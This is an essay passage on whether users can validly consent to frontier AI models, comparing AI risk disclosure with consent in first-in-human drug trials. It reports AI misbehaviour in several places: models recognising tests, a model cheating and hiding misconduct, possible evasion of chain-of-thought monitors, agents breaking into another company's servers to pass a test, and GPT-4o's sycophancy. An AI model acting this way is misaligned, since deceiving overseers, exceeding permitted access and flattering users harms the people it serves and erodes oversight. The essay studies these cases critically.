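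Developers already publish a good deal about their models. Most major releases come with a system card, which describes the model's abilities, test results and known faults. Anthropic published the figures on Claude Sonnet 4.5's growing awareness of tests in a system card, giving readers a reason to be careful with the model's safety scores. OpenAI announced Astra in an overview that also reported a decline in the company's ability to monitor it.

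Developers can also show that some faults are becoming rarer. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that "hallucinations", in which a model makes up facts, have become less common. OpenAI ran Astra on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, where it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also reports that Astra is much harder to trick into ignoring its safety training.

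The figure for misbehaviour is useful, but it compares two models and doesn't give the chance that Astra will do something harmful on a given day. If the monitors that raised the flags relied on the chain of thought, some of the improvement could come from Astra's tendency to put less incriminating information there. Spence's one percent was a better kind of number because it measured how often a particular harm followed an ordinary operation. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantified assurances that a model will avoid specific harmful behaviours, as engineers in mature safety-critical industries often must.

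Sol cheated and concealed misconduct fairly openly, and OpenAI noticed and reported it. METR found this reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as a systematic effort to gain power. METR said that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This caution is sensible, but it means that developers could no longer reassure METR with a clean record alone. METR thinks that finding out whether such a model was hiding its faults would take deep access to a company's internal systems, which outside evaluators don't normally get.

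### Is some of this ignorance permanent?

Better tools, longer studies or more openness might reduce most of the ignorance described so far, but Yampolskiy argues that some of it is permanent. He gives his reasons in two papers, whose proofs and arguments are mainly about systems more intelligent than any human.

*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) adds a mathematical argument to his dilemma about explaining a rejected loan application. Any decision, together with the data and the model that produced it, can be written as a very long number. A complete but simpler explanation would be a shorter number from which one could recover the original. There are fewer short numbers than long ones, so no method can shorten every long number without giving two of them the same short version. He concludes that some decisions have no complete explanation simpler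 than the model.

The counting is correct, but it shows only that some numbers can't be shortened, not that the decisions of any actual model are among them. Numbers with regular patterns can be shortened a great deal, and findings like the steps from Dallas to Austin suggest that models contain such patterns. Yampolskiy also considers an AI that makes only decisions it can explain. He rejects the idea because those decisions would sometimes be worse than the best available, but people who care about consent might accept that trade-off.

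*Unpredictability of AI* (2019) gives a proof by contradiction that nobody can accurately predict every decision of a superintelligent system. A person who could do so could also make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the system. But a superintelligent system is by definition smarter than any person.

It is unclear whether this proof applies to frontier models. The columnist Parmy Olson writes in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* that the leaders of OpenAI and Nvidia now say the software has become smarter than humans. Even if they are right on some measure, the proof applies only to a system that outdoes every person, and it rules out only exact prediction of each step. Yampolskiy accepts that people can make statistical predictions about such systems and can often foresee the overall outcome. He notes that the makers of the chess computer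 Deep Blue didn't know its next move but knew that it would try to win.

People could judge whether Deep Blue was dangerous without knowing what moves it would make, but an agent that can act on the internet may cause harm through the particular steps it takes. In July, OpenAI knew that its agents' goal was to solve the test, but did not foresee that they would go through another company's servers to do it. The case fits Yampolskiy's point that a system can take many paths to a goal and that most of them are undesirable. His proof does not cover this case, however, because OpenAI could have made this path much harder to take, or noticed it sooner, without being smarter than its agents.

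Yampolskiy's conclusion in the same paper is more modest than his later remarks in interviews. He writes that unpredictability rules out AI that is 100% safe, but that people can still aim for safer AI because they can predict some things about it. Consent doesn't require complete safety, since a patient can knowingly accept a one percent chance of paralysis from an operation. These papers therefore don't establish that developers will always be unable to describe the material risks of existing models. They give more support to that claim about a future superintelligence, for which even the rough statistics might come too late.

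### How far the experts disagree about catastrophe

The largest risk a developer might have to disclose is that advanced AI could kill everyone. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. TechCentral.ie also quotes Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, who said that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

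Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable". Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

Sceptics reject these warnings for different reasons. Amjad Masad, whose company Replit builds on Anthropic's models, told Olson that he doubts AI will improve itself as explosively as Anthropic expects, because it will meet bottlenecks that take years to solve. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, disputes the source of the warnings more than their probability. He argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate and built up a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand,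 and that journalists defer to them.

Ball is right that building a system doesn't make someone an authority on the future of humanity. The senior staff Marks describes may be more worried because they know more, or because people who already believed in the danger joined Anthropic early and rose through it. But a bad reason for believing a warning doesn't make the danger smaller, and Ball gives the public no estimate to use in place of Hubinger's. TechCentral.ie agrees with the warnings to a point but objects to how people assign the blame. It argues that if AI did kill everyone, the humans who promoted and built it in a hurry would be responsible.

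A developer cannot resolve this disagreement before asking for consent, but can disclose it. The risk would probably count as material under the standard in Montgomery, since most people would surely want to know that some of a system's developers think the technology has a one in ten chance of killing them, even if other experts think this absurd. An honest notice would include the range of opinion, who holds each view, what they stand to gain, and the fact that no one has a good method for choosing between the views.

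Doctors disagree about risks too, but they can usually base their estimates on a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Spence's one percent came from laminectomies that surgeons had already performed. There are no past cases of people building superintelligent AI, so Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement. It also covers everything that all AI developers might do over ten years, so someone deciding whether to accept the release of one model would still not know how much of that risk the model accounts for.

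## Does ignorance shared by the experts make consent invalid?

Medicine faced a version of this problem long before AI developers did. Doctors, lawyers and ethics committees routinely accept that the first person to take a new drug can give informed consent, even though the chemists who designed it don't know what it will do to her and there is no data from earlier patients. This is hard to reconcile with step 2 of the argument, which holds that consent requires an understanding of the material risks.

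### The first people to take a drug

The first human tests of a drug are usually phase 1 trials, in which researchers look for a safe dose. Under 45 CFR 46.116, the US federal rule on consent to research, they must describe any "reasonably foreseeable" risks to volunteers. Where appropriate, they must also warn of risks that are "currently unforeseeable" and promise to pass on significant new findings that might affect a volunteer's willingness to continue. The rule evidently allows that a person can consent without knowing every important risk, as long as she knows there may be others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that ethicists take the same view of side effects unknown purely because the research is at an early stage.

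A trial of TGN1412 challenges this view. TGN1412 was an antibody that stimulated certain immune cells, and its makers hoped it would treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis. In March 2006, researchers at a London hospital gave it to six healthy men, at one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. Ganesh Suntharalingam and colleagues reported in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* (2006) that the men's immune systems began to attack their own bodies within ninety minutes, and that all six were critically ill within a day. They survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers. Scientists later found that some human immune cells carry the drug's target while the same cells in those monkeys do not, so the animal tests could not have revealed the danger.

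If volunteers in uneventful trials consented, these six men presumably did too, because both groups had the same kind of gap in their knowledge when they agreed, and later events could not change what they knew then. Anyone who thinks that unknown serious risks make consent impossible must therefore say that nobody has ever validly consented to a first-in-human trial. That position is possible but hard to accept, because new medicines depend on such trials.

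The clearest mistake in London was giving the men their infusions minutes apart, which left the researchers no time to learn from the first man's reaction. This mistake had little to do with consent. An expert group appointed by the British government later recommended leaving a gap between the first volunteers in such trials. A gap could have spared the other five men, but the first man would still have known no more about his own risk.

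Volunteers also fail to understand things that researchers do know. *Participants' Understanding of Informed Consent in Clinical Trials over Three Decades* (Nguyen Thanh Tam and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 103 studies. About three quarters of participants understood that they could leave at any time, and about two thirds understood the risks and side effects. Only about half understood what a placebo was or that chance would decide which treatment they got. When asked, 55% could name at least one risk. A theory that requires real understanding would therefore invalidate a good deal of existing consent, even in trials where the experts know the risks well.

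### Understanding as control over one's life

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp accept a demanding theory of this kind. They treat informed consent as a form of autonomous choice, and hold that a choice is less autonomous the more it rests on false beliefs about things that matter to it. They require substantial but not complete understanding. Beauchamp later wrote that grasping the material facts is generally enough, but that missing even one risk can sometimes make a person's understanding inadequate.

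The theory is most attractive when somebody lies. *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* (James Stacey Taylor, 2024) describes a man with high blood pressure who refuses any drug with sexual side effects. His doctor knows that a certain drug often causes them but tells him it doesn't. The man takes it willingly, but he never decided to run the risk he most wanted to avoid.

Now suppose the doctor is honest and nobody knows about the side effect. The man knows as little as he did before. If consent depends on what he understands, the doctor's honesty cannot make up for the missing fact. This is the strongest argument for step 2, because it explains why even a blameless developer might be unable to obtain consent.

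Some philosophers think no one can understand certain treatments until they have had them. They call an experience transformative if it radically changes what a person knows or who she is, including what she values. A surrogate mother, for instance, cannot be sure beforehand how she will feel about giving up the baby. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* raises the same problem for patients who take psychedelic drugs in therapy. The drug might change what a patient values, so she might be unable to judge in advance whether the change would be good for her.

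Even the demanding theory doesn't clearly support step 2, because "the material facts" is ambiguous. It could mean every fact that would matter to the decision, including those nobody has discovered. On that reading, the first person to take a drug can't consent. It could also mean only the facts that somebody knows. One of those facts is that the drug may have serious effects nobody knows about, and an ordinary adult can understand this.

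### What the person asking must do

Other philosophers put less weight on what the volunteer understands and more on how the researcher treats her. Gopal Sreenivasan argues that researchers meet their obligation if they give people a real opportunity to understand. He worries that a strict test of comprehension would nearly stop recruitment for many trials. Danielle Bromwich and Joseph Millum require researchers to disclose a great deal and avoid fraud, but the volunteer need only understand that someone is asking for her consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she would be allowing them to do. Tom Dougherty also makes valid consent depend on whether the person receiving it has met a duty to disclose.

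On these accounts, a developer that has told people everything it knows has done what it owes them. Nobody can have a duty to disclose a fact that nobody knows. But a developer could still be at fault for its ignorance if it negligently skipped a cheap test that would have revealed a danger.

Good disclosure may not be enough for valid consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if a doctor explains a risk well but then discovers that her patient has misunderstood it, she should make some effort to explain it again. If the only aim were to avoid fraud, her first explanation would have been enough. In a 2021 University at Buffalo discussion, the philosopher Stephen Kershnar raised another objection, that a patient's consent seems valid if a third party gives her all the relevant information, even though her doctor told her nothing. Kershnar concludes that validity depends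 on the consenting person's own psychology and its relation to what happens to her. If he is right, independent testers and journalists could help people consent to AI even when a company discloses nothing, but a company's disclosures would not help people who had not taken them in.

Bromwich and Millum's account, though undemanding, also has trouble with AI agents. The first volunteer for a drug may not know what it will do to her, but she knows that she is letting someone put a particular substance into her body. A person who lets an agent act on her computer may not even know what actions she is permitting, because neither she nor the developer can list the ways the agent might try to finish a task.

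Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer propose a sliding scale, in which the understanding that consent requires depends on a study's risks and benefits, according to a summary by PRIM&R, an American research ethics association. Researchers can accept weaker understanding in a low-risk study, since it would be unfair to exclude people from research that is likely to be good for them. This is sensible for trials, but applying the scale requires somebody to know roughly how large the risk is. A frontier model looks like a low-risk product when someone uses it for help with a letter. If Hubinger's 10% is the relevant figure, the release of ever more capable models is among the riskiest things anyone has proposed. Consent would have to meet very different standards under these two descriptions, and experts disagree about which is better.

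### Being wrong and being unsure

Arnon Keren and Ori Lev argue that all these theories have overlooked a distinction between kinds of ignorance. Error is believing something false. Suspending ignorance is their term for having considered a question and formed no belief either way. In their 2022 work on informed consent, they hold that error often invalidates consent but suspending ignorance does not.

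Their reason is that people can take into account only the gaps in their knowledge that they are aware of. If a patient knows that nobody has settled whether a pill is dangerous, she can ask herself whether she would take it if it were, and may decide that it is worth the risk. She has no reason to ask this if she wrongly believes that the pill is harmless. In the honest version of the blood pressure case, the man's consent fails because he believes the drug has no sexual side effects. If his doctor had told him that nobody had checked, he could have decided what to do about it.

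This makes the public's beliefs about AI more important than the experts' ignorance. If Yampolskiy is right that most people overestimate how well developers understand AI, and if they rely on that belief when they decide to use it, then on Keren and Lev's view this error may well make their consent invalid. The remedy is to correct the error, which doesn't require explaining the inner workings of a model.

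A harder case is ignorance of something a person has never considered, which Keren and Lev call deep ignorance and leave aside. Many of a new technology's unpleasant surprises are of this kind. Before July 2026, probably few users of OpenAI's products had asked themselves whether its agents might break into another company's servers to pass a test. A general warning about unforeseeable risks does not fully solve this problem. Keren and Lev observe that if knowing you are fallible were enough to cure every error, a lesson in epistemology would be enough for valid consent to any treatment. A similar objection applies to a single line about unknown risks at the bottom of a long form.

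Describing risks by their outcomes helps people consider dangers whose causes nobody has foreseen. The men in the London drug trial could have asked whether the drug might kill them without foreseeing an immune reaction. A volunteer can consider the warning "This could kill you, and we can't say how" without knowing the mechanism. Warnings about AI can likewise name outcomes such as death, job loss or theft of personal data. This works less well for slow changes in how people think or govern themselves, because a person might not recognise the outcome as a loss until it has happened.

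### Raccoons and Stalin's skis

Taylor rejects the assumption, shared by Faden and Beauchamp, that ignorance makes a person less autonomous. His main example is Seamus, a Scot who knows American wildlife only from cartoons and thinks raccoons are three to five inches long. When he meets some of normal size in America, he calls the police to report monsters. He is badly mistaken, but the call is entirely his own idea. Taylor argues that whether Seamus directed himself depends on facts about Seamus, not on the size of raccoons.

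Deception is different because another person takes over the decision. The doctor who lied about the blood pressure drug had decided that her patient would take it, and she lied to make that happen. A doctor who makes the same false statement by mistake leaves the decision to the patient.

Taylor thinks consent requires more knowledge than autonomy does. He imagines a woman whose religion forbids anyone to cut human skin deliberately. She agrees to a biopsy, believing it involves only a tube down the throat. She made the decision herself, but when she wakes up with an incision, she can rightly say she never consented to it. In another case, which Taylor takes from Dougherty, Courtney agrees to store some antique skis for a friend. She refuses on principle to store anything that belonged to a dictator, and neither of them knows that the skis were Stalin's. Taylor concludes that she has not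 consented to storing them.

A deal-breaker is a fact that would have changed the person's decision had they known it. On Taylor's view, ignorance of a deal-breaker makes consent invalid if the fact concerns the thing agreed to, including its history, but not if it concerns a better alternative. For example, someone who agrees to date Jill without knowing that Jack was available has still consented to date Jill.

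The argument about Seamus is open to doubt. A driver whose steering wheel has come loose can turn the wheel, but he isn't directing the car. Taylor would say, correctly, that he directs his attempt. But patients usually want control over what happens to their bodies as well as over their attempts, and they need accurate information for that.

An awkward consequence of Taylor's account of consent is that nobody can tell, when people accept a frontier model, which of them have really consented. Their consent may be real, because the model may have no deal-breaking properties. But if it has one that nobody has found, those who accepted it believing it had no such flaw did not consent, even though they and the developer thought they had.

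The natural solution is for people to consent to the unknown risk itself. Taylor says a person consents to roughly what she had in mind. If a volunteer had in mind "a drug that might seriously injure me in ways nobody can predict", then a serious injury falls within what she agreed to. The woman at the biopsy had nothing like that in mind. So a warning about unknown risks informs a person and also changes what she is consenting to, and it has to be prominent enough that she has those risks in mind when she agrees.

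### When nobody can remove the ignorance

The philosopher Daniel Villiger argues that consent can be valid even where that seems least likely, when a patient can learn what a treatment will do to her only by having it. *Autonomy Under Ignorance* (Fyfe and Lanphier, 2025), a response to Villiger, distinguishes changes in what a patient knows from changes in who she is. Villiger holds that neither has to make consent invalid.

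Some of Villiger's evidence is empirical. People who feel that one of their limbs does not belong to them sometimes tie up a leg for a while to learn what living without it would be like. In one study of 21 people with this condition who had an amputation, the participants were very happy with the result. Large majorities of surrogate mothers also say they don't regret their decision. Villiger draws cautious conclusions from this, since a treatment may have changed people into the sort who approve of it. A patient can also regret a risk that she fully understood when she took it.

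His theoretical argument matters more for AI. He holds that doctors must help patients understand what is medically known and must openly discuss what is not. Patients can then understand that unknown outcomes are possible and choose to face them. A doctor breaks no duty by failing to supply knowledge that doesn't exist, because nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. If such ignorance did invalidate consent, doctors would have to refuse these treatments to competent adults who wanted them, which would take away the control over their lives that the consent rule is meant to protect.

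The argument from impossibility may show that the developer is blameless, but it doesn't show that the user's consent is valid. A doctor can't explain an operation to an unconscious patient, and nobody blames her for this, but the patient still hasn't consented. Villiger's point about paternalism is stronger, at least where people risk only their own lives. It would be presumptuous to tell a dying patient that she may not try a new drug because nobody understands it well enough.

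His cases also differ importantly from frontier models in how much evidence there is from people who have already made the same choice. A woman deciding whether to become a surrogate doesn't know how it will feel for her, and to some extent neither does her doctor, but thousands of women have done it, and researchers have asked many of them about it. The first person to take a new drug has less to go on, and someone asked to accept the arrival of superintelligent AI has no predecessors.

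### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone could explain how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully understand why lithium steadies mood in bipolar disorder. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Carnegie Mellon philosopher Alex London uses such examples to argue that medicine should not require explanations of AI that it doesn't require of drugs. Knowledge of causes in medicine is often incomplete or wrong, so carefully measuring results is usually a better guide to whether something works.

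In the 1980s, many doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which can precede sudden death. The explanation was convincing, but when researchers compared two of these drugs with a placebo, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs. A patient who knew only the death rates would have been better informed than one who understood only the theory.

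*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects arguments for and against requiring explanations from clinical AI. One opponent claims that informed consent has only ever required patients to know a treatment's possible benefits and harms, not how it works. An argument for the requirement is that patients deserve to know how a doctor reached an upsetting diagnosis, because an explanation treats them with dignity. That is a good reason to explain when possible, but it doesn't invalidate a patient's consent to lithium, even though experts don't fully understand how the drug works.

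London's argument removes one common reason for accepting step 2, because it shows that people can consent to a model's use without anyone tracing its billions of connections. But it relies on measured results instead of an explanation, so it is only as good as the measurements. For a program that looks for one disease in X-rays, researchers can compare its answers with what doctors later find in the same patients. A frontier model has no such limited task, and it may be able to tell a test from real use. If its test results don't predict how it behaves in real use, people have neither an explanation nor the statistics that London would accept instead.

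### Institutions in place of knowledge

In *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024), Etye Steinberg discusses AI that can change how it operates over time, so that nobody who clicks "agree" can know what they are agreeing to for the future. He calls this the problem of radical ignorance and accepts that it makes informed consent to certain kinds of AI impossible. But he notes that people seem able to consent in other situations where they are radically ignorant. He explains this by arguing that consent can be valid without being perfectly informed under "certain institutional, autonomy-protecting conditions".

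In reply to the five-step argument, Steinberg can grant that nobody can give *informed* consent to some AI systems but deny that this makes using them impermissible, because another kind of consent may be good enough. He is writing about systems that rewrite themselves while people use them, which most frontier models don't do. But companies often alter and replace their models, so a person who signs up for a chatbot in January may be talking to a different model by June.

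Whether consent is valid when the experts are also ignorant depends on the institutional conditions, and drug trials suggest what some of these might be. An ethics committee with no stake in the drug reviews the plan before anyone can volunteer. Researchers start with low doses and few people, and someone has the authority to stop the trial if volunteers are harmed. Volunteers hear about new findings and can leave. The first volunteer still can't know what will happen to her, but these safeguards limit the harm that could come from not knowing and give her a reason to trust the people asking for her consent.

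Institutions of this sort already supply much of the justification that people attribute to consent. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* argues that many medical decisions are justified by how the people responsible balance legitimate values, including justice and patients' welfare, rather than by respect for patients' autonomy.

If Steinberg is right, whether people can consent to frontier models depends partly on how well others supervise the developers. That supervision is currently much weaker than in drug trials. METR, for example, needed OpenAI's approval before it could publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Few volunteers would trust a research ethics committee that needed a drug company's permission to publish its doubts. Calling the result "consent" could also mislead, because with a sufficiently trustworthy regulator, a person might reasonably accept almost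 anything without learning much about it, and the regulator would then have made most of the decision for her.

### Two consent forms

The difference between drugs and frontier models is easier to see in what a volunteer would read. In *Risks and Benefits of Phase 1 Oncology Trials, 1991 through 2002*, Elizabeth Horstmann and colleagues (2005) examined 460 trials of cancer drugs with 11,935 participants. Treatment killed 0.49% of them, or about 58 people. Among those whose tumours the researchers could assess, the cancer shrank substantially or disappeared in 10.6%. In trials of a single new chemotherapy drug, that figure was only 4.4%.

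An honest risk paragraph for a new chemotherapy drug might read:

> Nobody has taken this drug before. In earlier phase 1 cancer trials, about 1 in 200 people died from the effects of the treatment. Among those with detailed records, about 1 in 7 had at least one life-threatening side effect. Tumours shrank substantially or disappeared in about 1 in 10 people, but in only about 1 in 23 when the treatment was a single new chemotherapy drug, as it is here. Your chances may be better or worse, because those trials tested other drugs. This drug may also harm you in ways nobody can yet foresee. We will start with a low dose and tell you if we learn anything that might change your mind. You can stop at any time, but the doses you have already taken may keep affecting you.

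The researchers know almost nothing about what this drug does in humans, so they estimate its risks and benefits from trials of other new cancer drugs. The estimate depends on which trials they use. The full set had about 22 responses for every death from treatment, while the trials of single new chemotherapy drugs had about 8. But the death rate was about half a percent in both. A patient with advanced cancer can weigh that risk against her prospects without the trial.

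An imaginary developer, drawing on what several real ones have disclosed, might write the same paragraph for a frontier model:

> Nobody has a complete list of what this model can do. We tested it for several serious dangers, but models can sometimes recognise a test and may behave differently outside it. In simulated coding tasks, it set off about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as our previous model, but we can't convert that into a chance that it will harm you. During tests in 2026, models from several companies broke into other organisations' computers. At least one senior AI researcher puts the chance that AI will kill all humans in the next decade at more than 10%, while other experts think such fears are absurd. Nobody has a reliable way to decide who is right, or to work out how much this model adds to the danger. The model may also cause harms that nobody can foresee.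 You can stop using it at any time, but other people's use may still affect you.

An ordinary reader can understand most of this, and it would correct the mistaken belief that the developers have everything under control. It probably meets the duty to disclose, as Dougherty or Villiger would understand it. But while the cancer patient learns roughly how often people in her position die, the AI user learns only how the model compares with another and that experts disagree.

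### Is "we do not know" enough?

A developer that has never run an obvious test should run it before claiming ignorance. A developer that has tested a model but can't tell whether the results hold outside the test has a more respectable claim to ignorance. It should still explain this, because a bare "we do not know" sounds like the boilerplate that people are used to ignoring. Readers may take it to mean that the risk is remote, which, on Keren and Lev's account, would replace one error with another.

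Suppose the developer has been diligent and the reader has understood. The lack of an agreed limit to the worst outcome doesn't by itself seem to prevent her from consenting to her own share of the risk, since "everyone might die" is easy to understand. The worst outcome for her in a phase 1 trial is also death, and the law allows her to take that risk. But an AI catastrophe would also harm people who haven't consented, and she can't consent for them, however well she understands the risk.

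The missing reference class is a more serious obstacle. Without one, she can't tell whether the risk is closer to that of a flight or Russian roulette. Faden and Beauchamp might reasonably deny that this amounts to substantial understanding. Villiger, like Keren and Lev, could reply that people sometimes have to decide without odds, and that she knows she is doing so. This reply seems right for a competent adult who risks only herself and has a reason to take the gamble, as the Belmont commission's "reasonable volunteer" does. If so, Step 2 is too strong as worded, because she needs to understand what is known and how much is unknown, not every material risk. But the less she knows about the odds, the more her consent depends on other protections, above all being able to change her mind.

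Even the right to leave a medical trial has limits. The men in London could not withdraw once the drug TGN1412 was in their blood, but it would be strange to conclude that this made their consent void. Most trials, however, give a volunteer repeated doses, and she can decide again before each one, knowing whatever the researchers have learned since the last. Her first consent can rest on very little information because she can still refuse later, when she knows more.

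Withdrawing from AI is much harder than withdrawing from a clinical trial. *Can AI be Consentful?* argues that people can't meaningfully withdraw consent to the use of their data in AI. Data & Society's *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* finds that real ways to opt out barely exist, even for unregulated apps and digital services sold directly to consumers. Opting out of a frontier model is even more limited, because a person can end only their own use. A woman can close her account, just as a trial volunteer can stop taking the pills, but that won't protect her if someone else's AI agent later breaks into her hospital's computers.

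## Do users and patients consent when they accept an AI product?

Someone who signs up for a chatbot is better placed to consent than almost anyone else the product affects, because she chose it, expects to gain from it and can close her account. It is hard to see whose consent would be valid if hers isn't. But if hers is valid, Yampolskiy was wrong to say that people couldn't consent even if they wanted to, at least to their own use.

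An adult customer is normally competent to decide, and clicking "agree" is a recognised way to authorise something. The doubts are about what she knows, what exactly she has agreed to and whether she could have refused.

### What a user knows when she clicks "agree"

By clicking, she accepts the terms of service, the contract that sets out what she and the company may do and usually limits what the company owes her if something goes wrong. The ethicist Odia Kane, writing for Data & Society, notes that most internet users don't read such documents. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Giada Pistilli and Bruna Trevelin of Hugging Face write that relying on long, often opaque terms creates "an illusion of choice". They add that privacy notices can change frequently, and that platforms often make no binding promises about how they will use people's data.

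Reading every word wouldn't help her much, because the contract is written to divide up legal responsibility rather than to warn her about risks. If Spence had asked Canterbury to sign a form limiting the hospital's liability, Canterbury still would not have known about the risk of paralysis.

System cards come closer to a medical warning, but understanding them takes a lot of technical knowledge, and a customer can sign up without opening one. Kershnar's view allows the customer to learn the facts from a journalist instead, but then whether she has consented depends on which articles she happened to read.

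Users probably learn more from experience than from either document. A woman who has drafted letters with a chatbot for a month has seen it invent a date or get a name wrong, so she reads each letter before she sends it. She understands the risks of that use quite well without knowing anything about how the model works. But she learns only about faults she can notice, and some faults make a model more pleasant to use. If she asks whether to stop taking a medicine, she may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one.

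### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 had such a fault. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains what went wrong.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

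OpenAI trains such a model by scoring its responses on several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users, and adjusting the model towards responses that score well. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. The new signal and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

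OpenAI's automated tests of the update mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, as this kind of flattery is called, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some of its expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

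OpenAI didn't announce the update, because it expected the change to be subtle. It describes its safety testing in system cards only for big launches, and it admits that its release notes didn't say enough. A user who had read everything OpenAI published would have learned little about what had changed.

Like its users, OpenAI did not know how the model would behave with hundreds of millions of people. But the company did know that it had trained the model partly on users' approval and that some experienced testers had misgivings, and it could have told users both.

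### Did accepting ChatGPT cover the update?

Someone who joined ChatGPT in January 2025 agreed to use the product as it was then, and may also have agreed to later versions. People subscribe to newspapers without seeing future issues, and blood donors in American trials can authorise research that nobody has yet designed. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year, so a regular user might well have expected more of them.

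But even a broad permission has limits. On Taylor's view, a person consents to roughly what she had in mind, and few people who want advice have in mind an adviser that agrees with whatever they say. OpenAI had already published a description of how its models should behave, the Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, so the update did not match the company's own description of its product.

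A company might reply that users who dislike a change can leave, so those who stay have accepted it. This is reasonable when a product becomes slower or more expensive, but much less so when the change makes people feel good about a product that is giving them worse advice. OpenAI's trial users gave the model good ratings partly because of its fault, and those ratings helped persuade the company to release it.

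OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates, explain their known limitations, and treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch. It may also let volunteers try some versions early. An announcement gives users a reason to watch for problems and a chance to reconsider using the product. But OpenAI could not have warned them of this fault, because it had not yet found it.

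### Three problems from the debate about data

Pistilli and Trevelin identify three problems that arise when people consent to the use of their data in AI. Accepting a product is different from handing over data, so only parts of their argument apply to deployment.

They call one the scope problem. A voice actor might let a company use his recordings to produce audiobooks, but the resulting model could also give financial advice or deliver hate speech in his voice. He can't foresee everything it might say, so his permission can't have covered it all. A chatbot user is usually in a better position because she sees each answer and can ignore it. She loses this advantage if she gives an agent access to her computer, because it may act before she sees what it is going to do. The scope problem therefore applies much more fully to agents than to chatbots.

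The temporality problem is that data consent has no clear end. Once a developer has trained a model on someone's data, removing its influence is difficult and may require retraining the model. Researchers are working on "machine unlearning", which aims to remove particular data without retraining, but it is hard to do at scale and can't take back text or images that people have already shared. A person can still stop using an AI product, but their consent to it, like consent to data use, becomes less relevant as the model changes. Pistilli and Trevelin call this "consent decay", and it can happen quickly, as four days of GPT-4o showed.

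The last problem is the autonomy trap, in which a free choice now reduces a person's freedom later. Someone who shares her financial history may help to build a system that puts her in a high-risk category and denies her a loan. Similarly, a student who lets a chatbot write all her essays might find two years later that she can't write one without it. This alone doesn't invalidate her consent, since people also restrict their future choices when they marry or take out a mortgage. But a borrower knows she is committing herself for decades, whereas the student might not notice what she is giving up, and nobody could have shown her much good evidence on long-term effects.

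Pistilli and Trevelin also discuss an alternative from Catherine Flick's 2009 doctoral thesis on consent in information technology. Following Manson and O'Neill, Flick treats consent as a waiver of particular expectations that people are otherwise entitled to hold. This suits AI products rather well, because a user can knowingly waive the expectation that every answer will be correct while still expecting the company not to give her a model that flatters her into bad decisions. She has to know which protections she is giving up, but she doesn't have to foresee every possible output. It is hard, however, to decide which expectations people hold by default when the technology is so new.

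### What it costs to refuse

In a June 2026 poll of 2,055 UK adults, 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to, but 42% deliberately limited their own use (King's College London, *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, 2026). People evidently have more control over their own use of AI than over their exposure to other people's use of it.

Kane describes two common ways to avoid giving data to apps and thinks neither works well. A person can turn off location tracking in one app, but a ride-hailing app may still record where she is. She can also give up her smartphone, but then she risks losing touch with her community. Opt-out forms are hard to use too. *Good Luck Opting Out* (Sherman and Kraczon, 2026) found manipulative design in the opt-out processes of many prominent platforms. EPIC's *AI firms use same deceptive opt-out tactics as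 data brokers* (2026) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI don't clearly link to their forms from their homepages or privacy policies. These forms only limit the sale and sharing of data, so submitting one does not opt a person out of AI.

Serious consequences of refusing don't make consent involuntary unless the person making the offer has unfairly narrowed the options. By that test, customers, workers, pupils and benefit claimants are in different positions.

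A customer who dislikes one chatbot can choose another or write her own letters, but an accountant whose manager tells her to use an AI assistant or lose her job doesn't have that freedom. Employers often impose new software, though, and people rarely ask whether the staff consent to using a spreadsheet. It seems more accurate to say that the accountant agreed to the job and that accepting the assistant adds little to that agreement. Her acceptance doesn't excuse her employer if the assistant is unsafe or monitors her unfairly.

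A fourteen-year-old whose teacher sets homework that uses a chatbot has even less choice. She has to attend school, she may be too young to consent on her own, and refusing might lower her marks.

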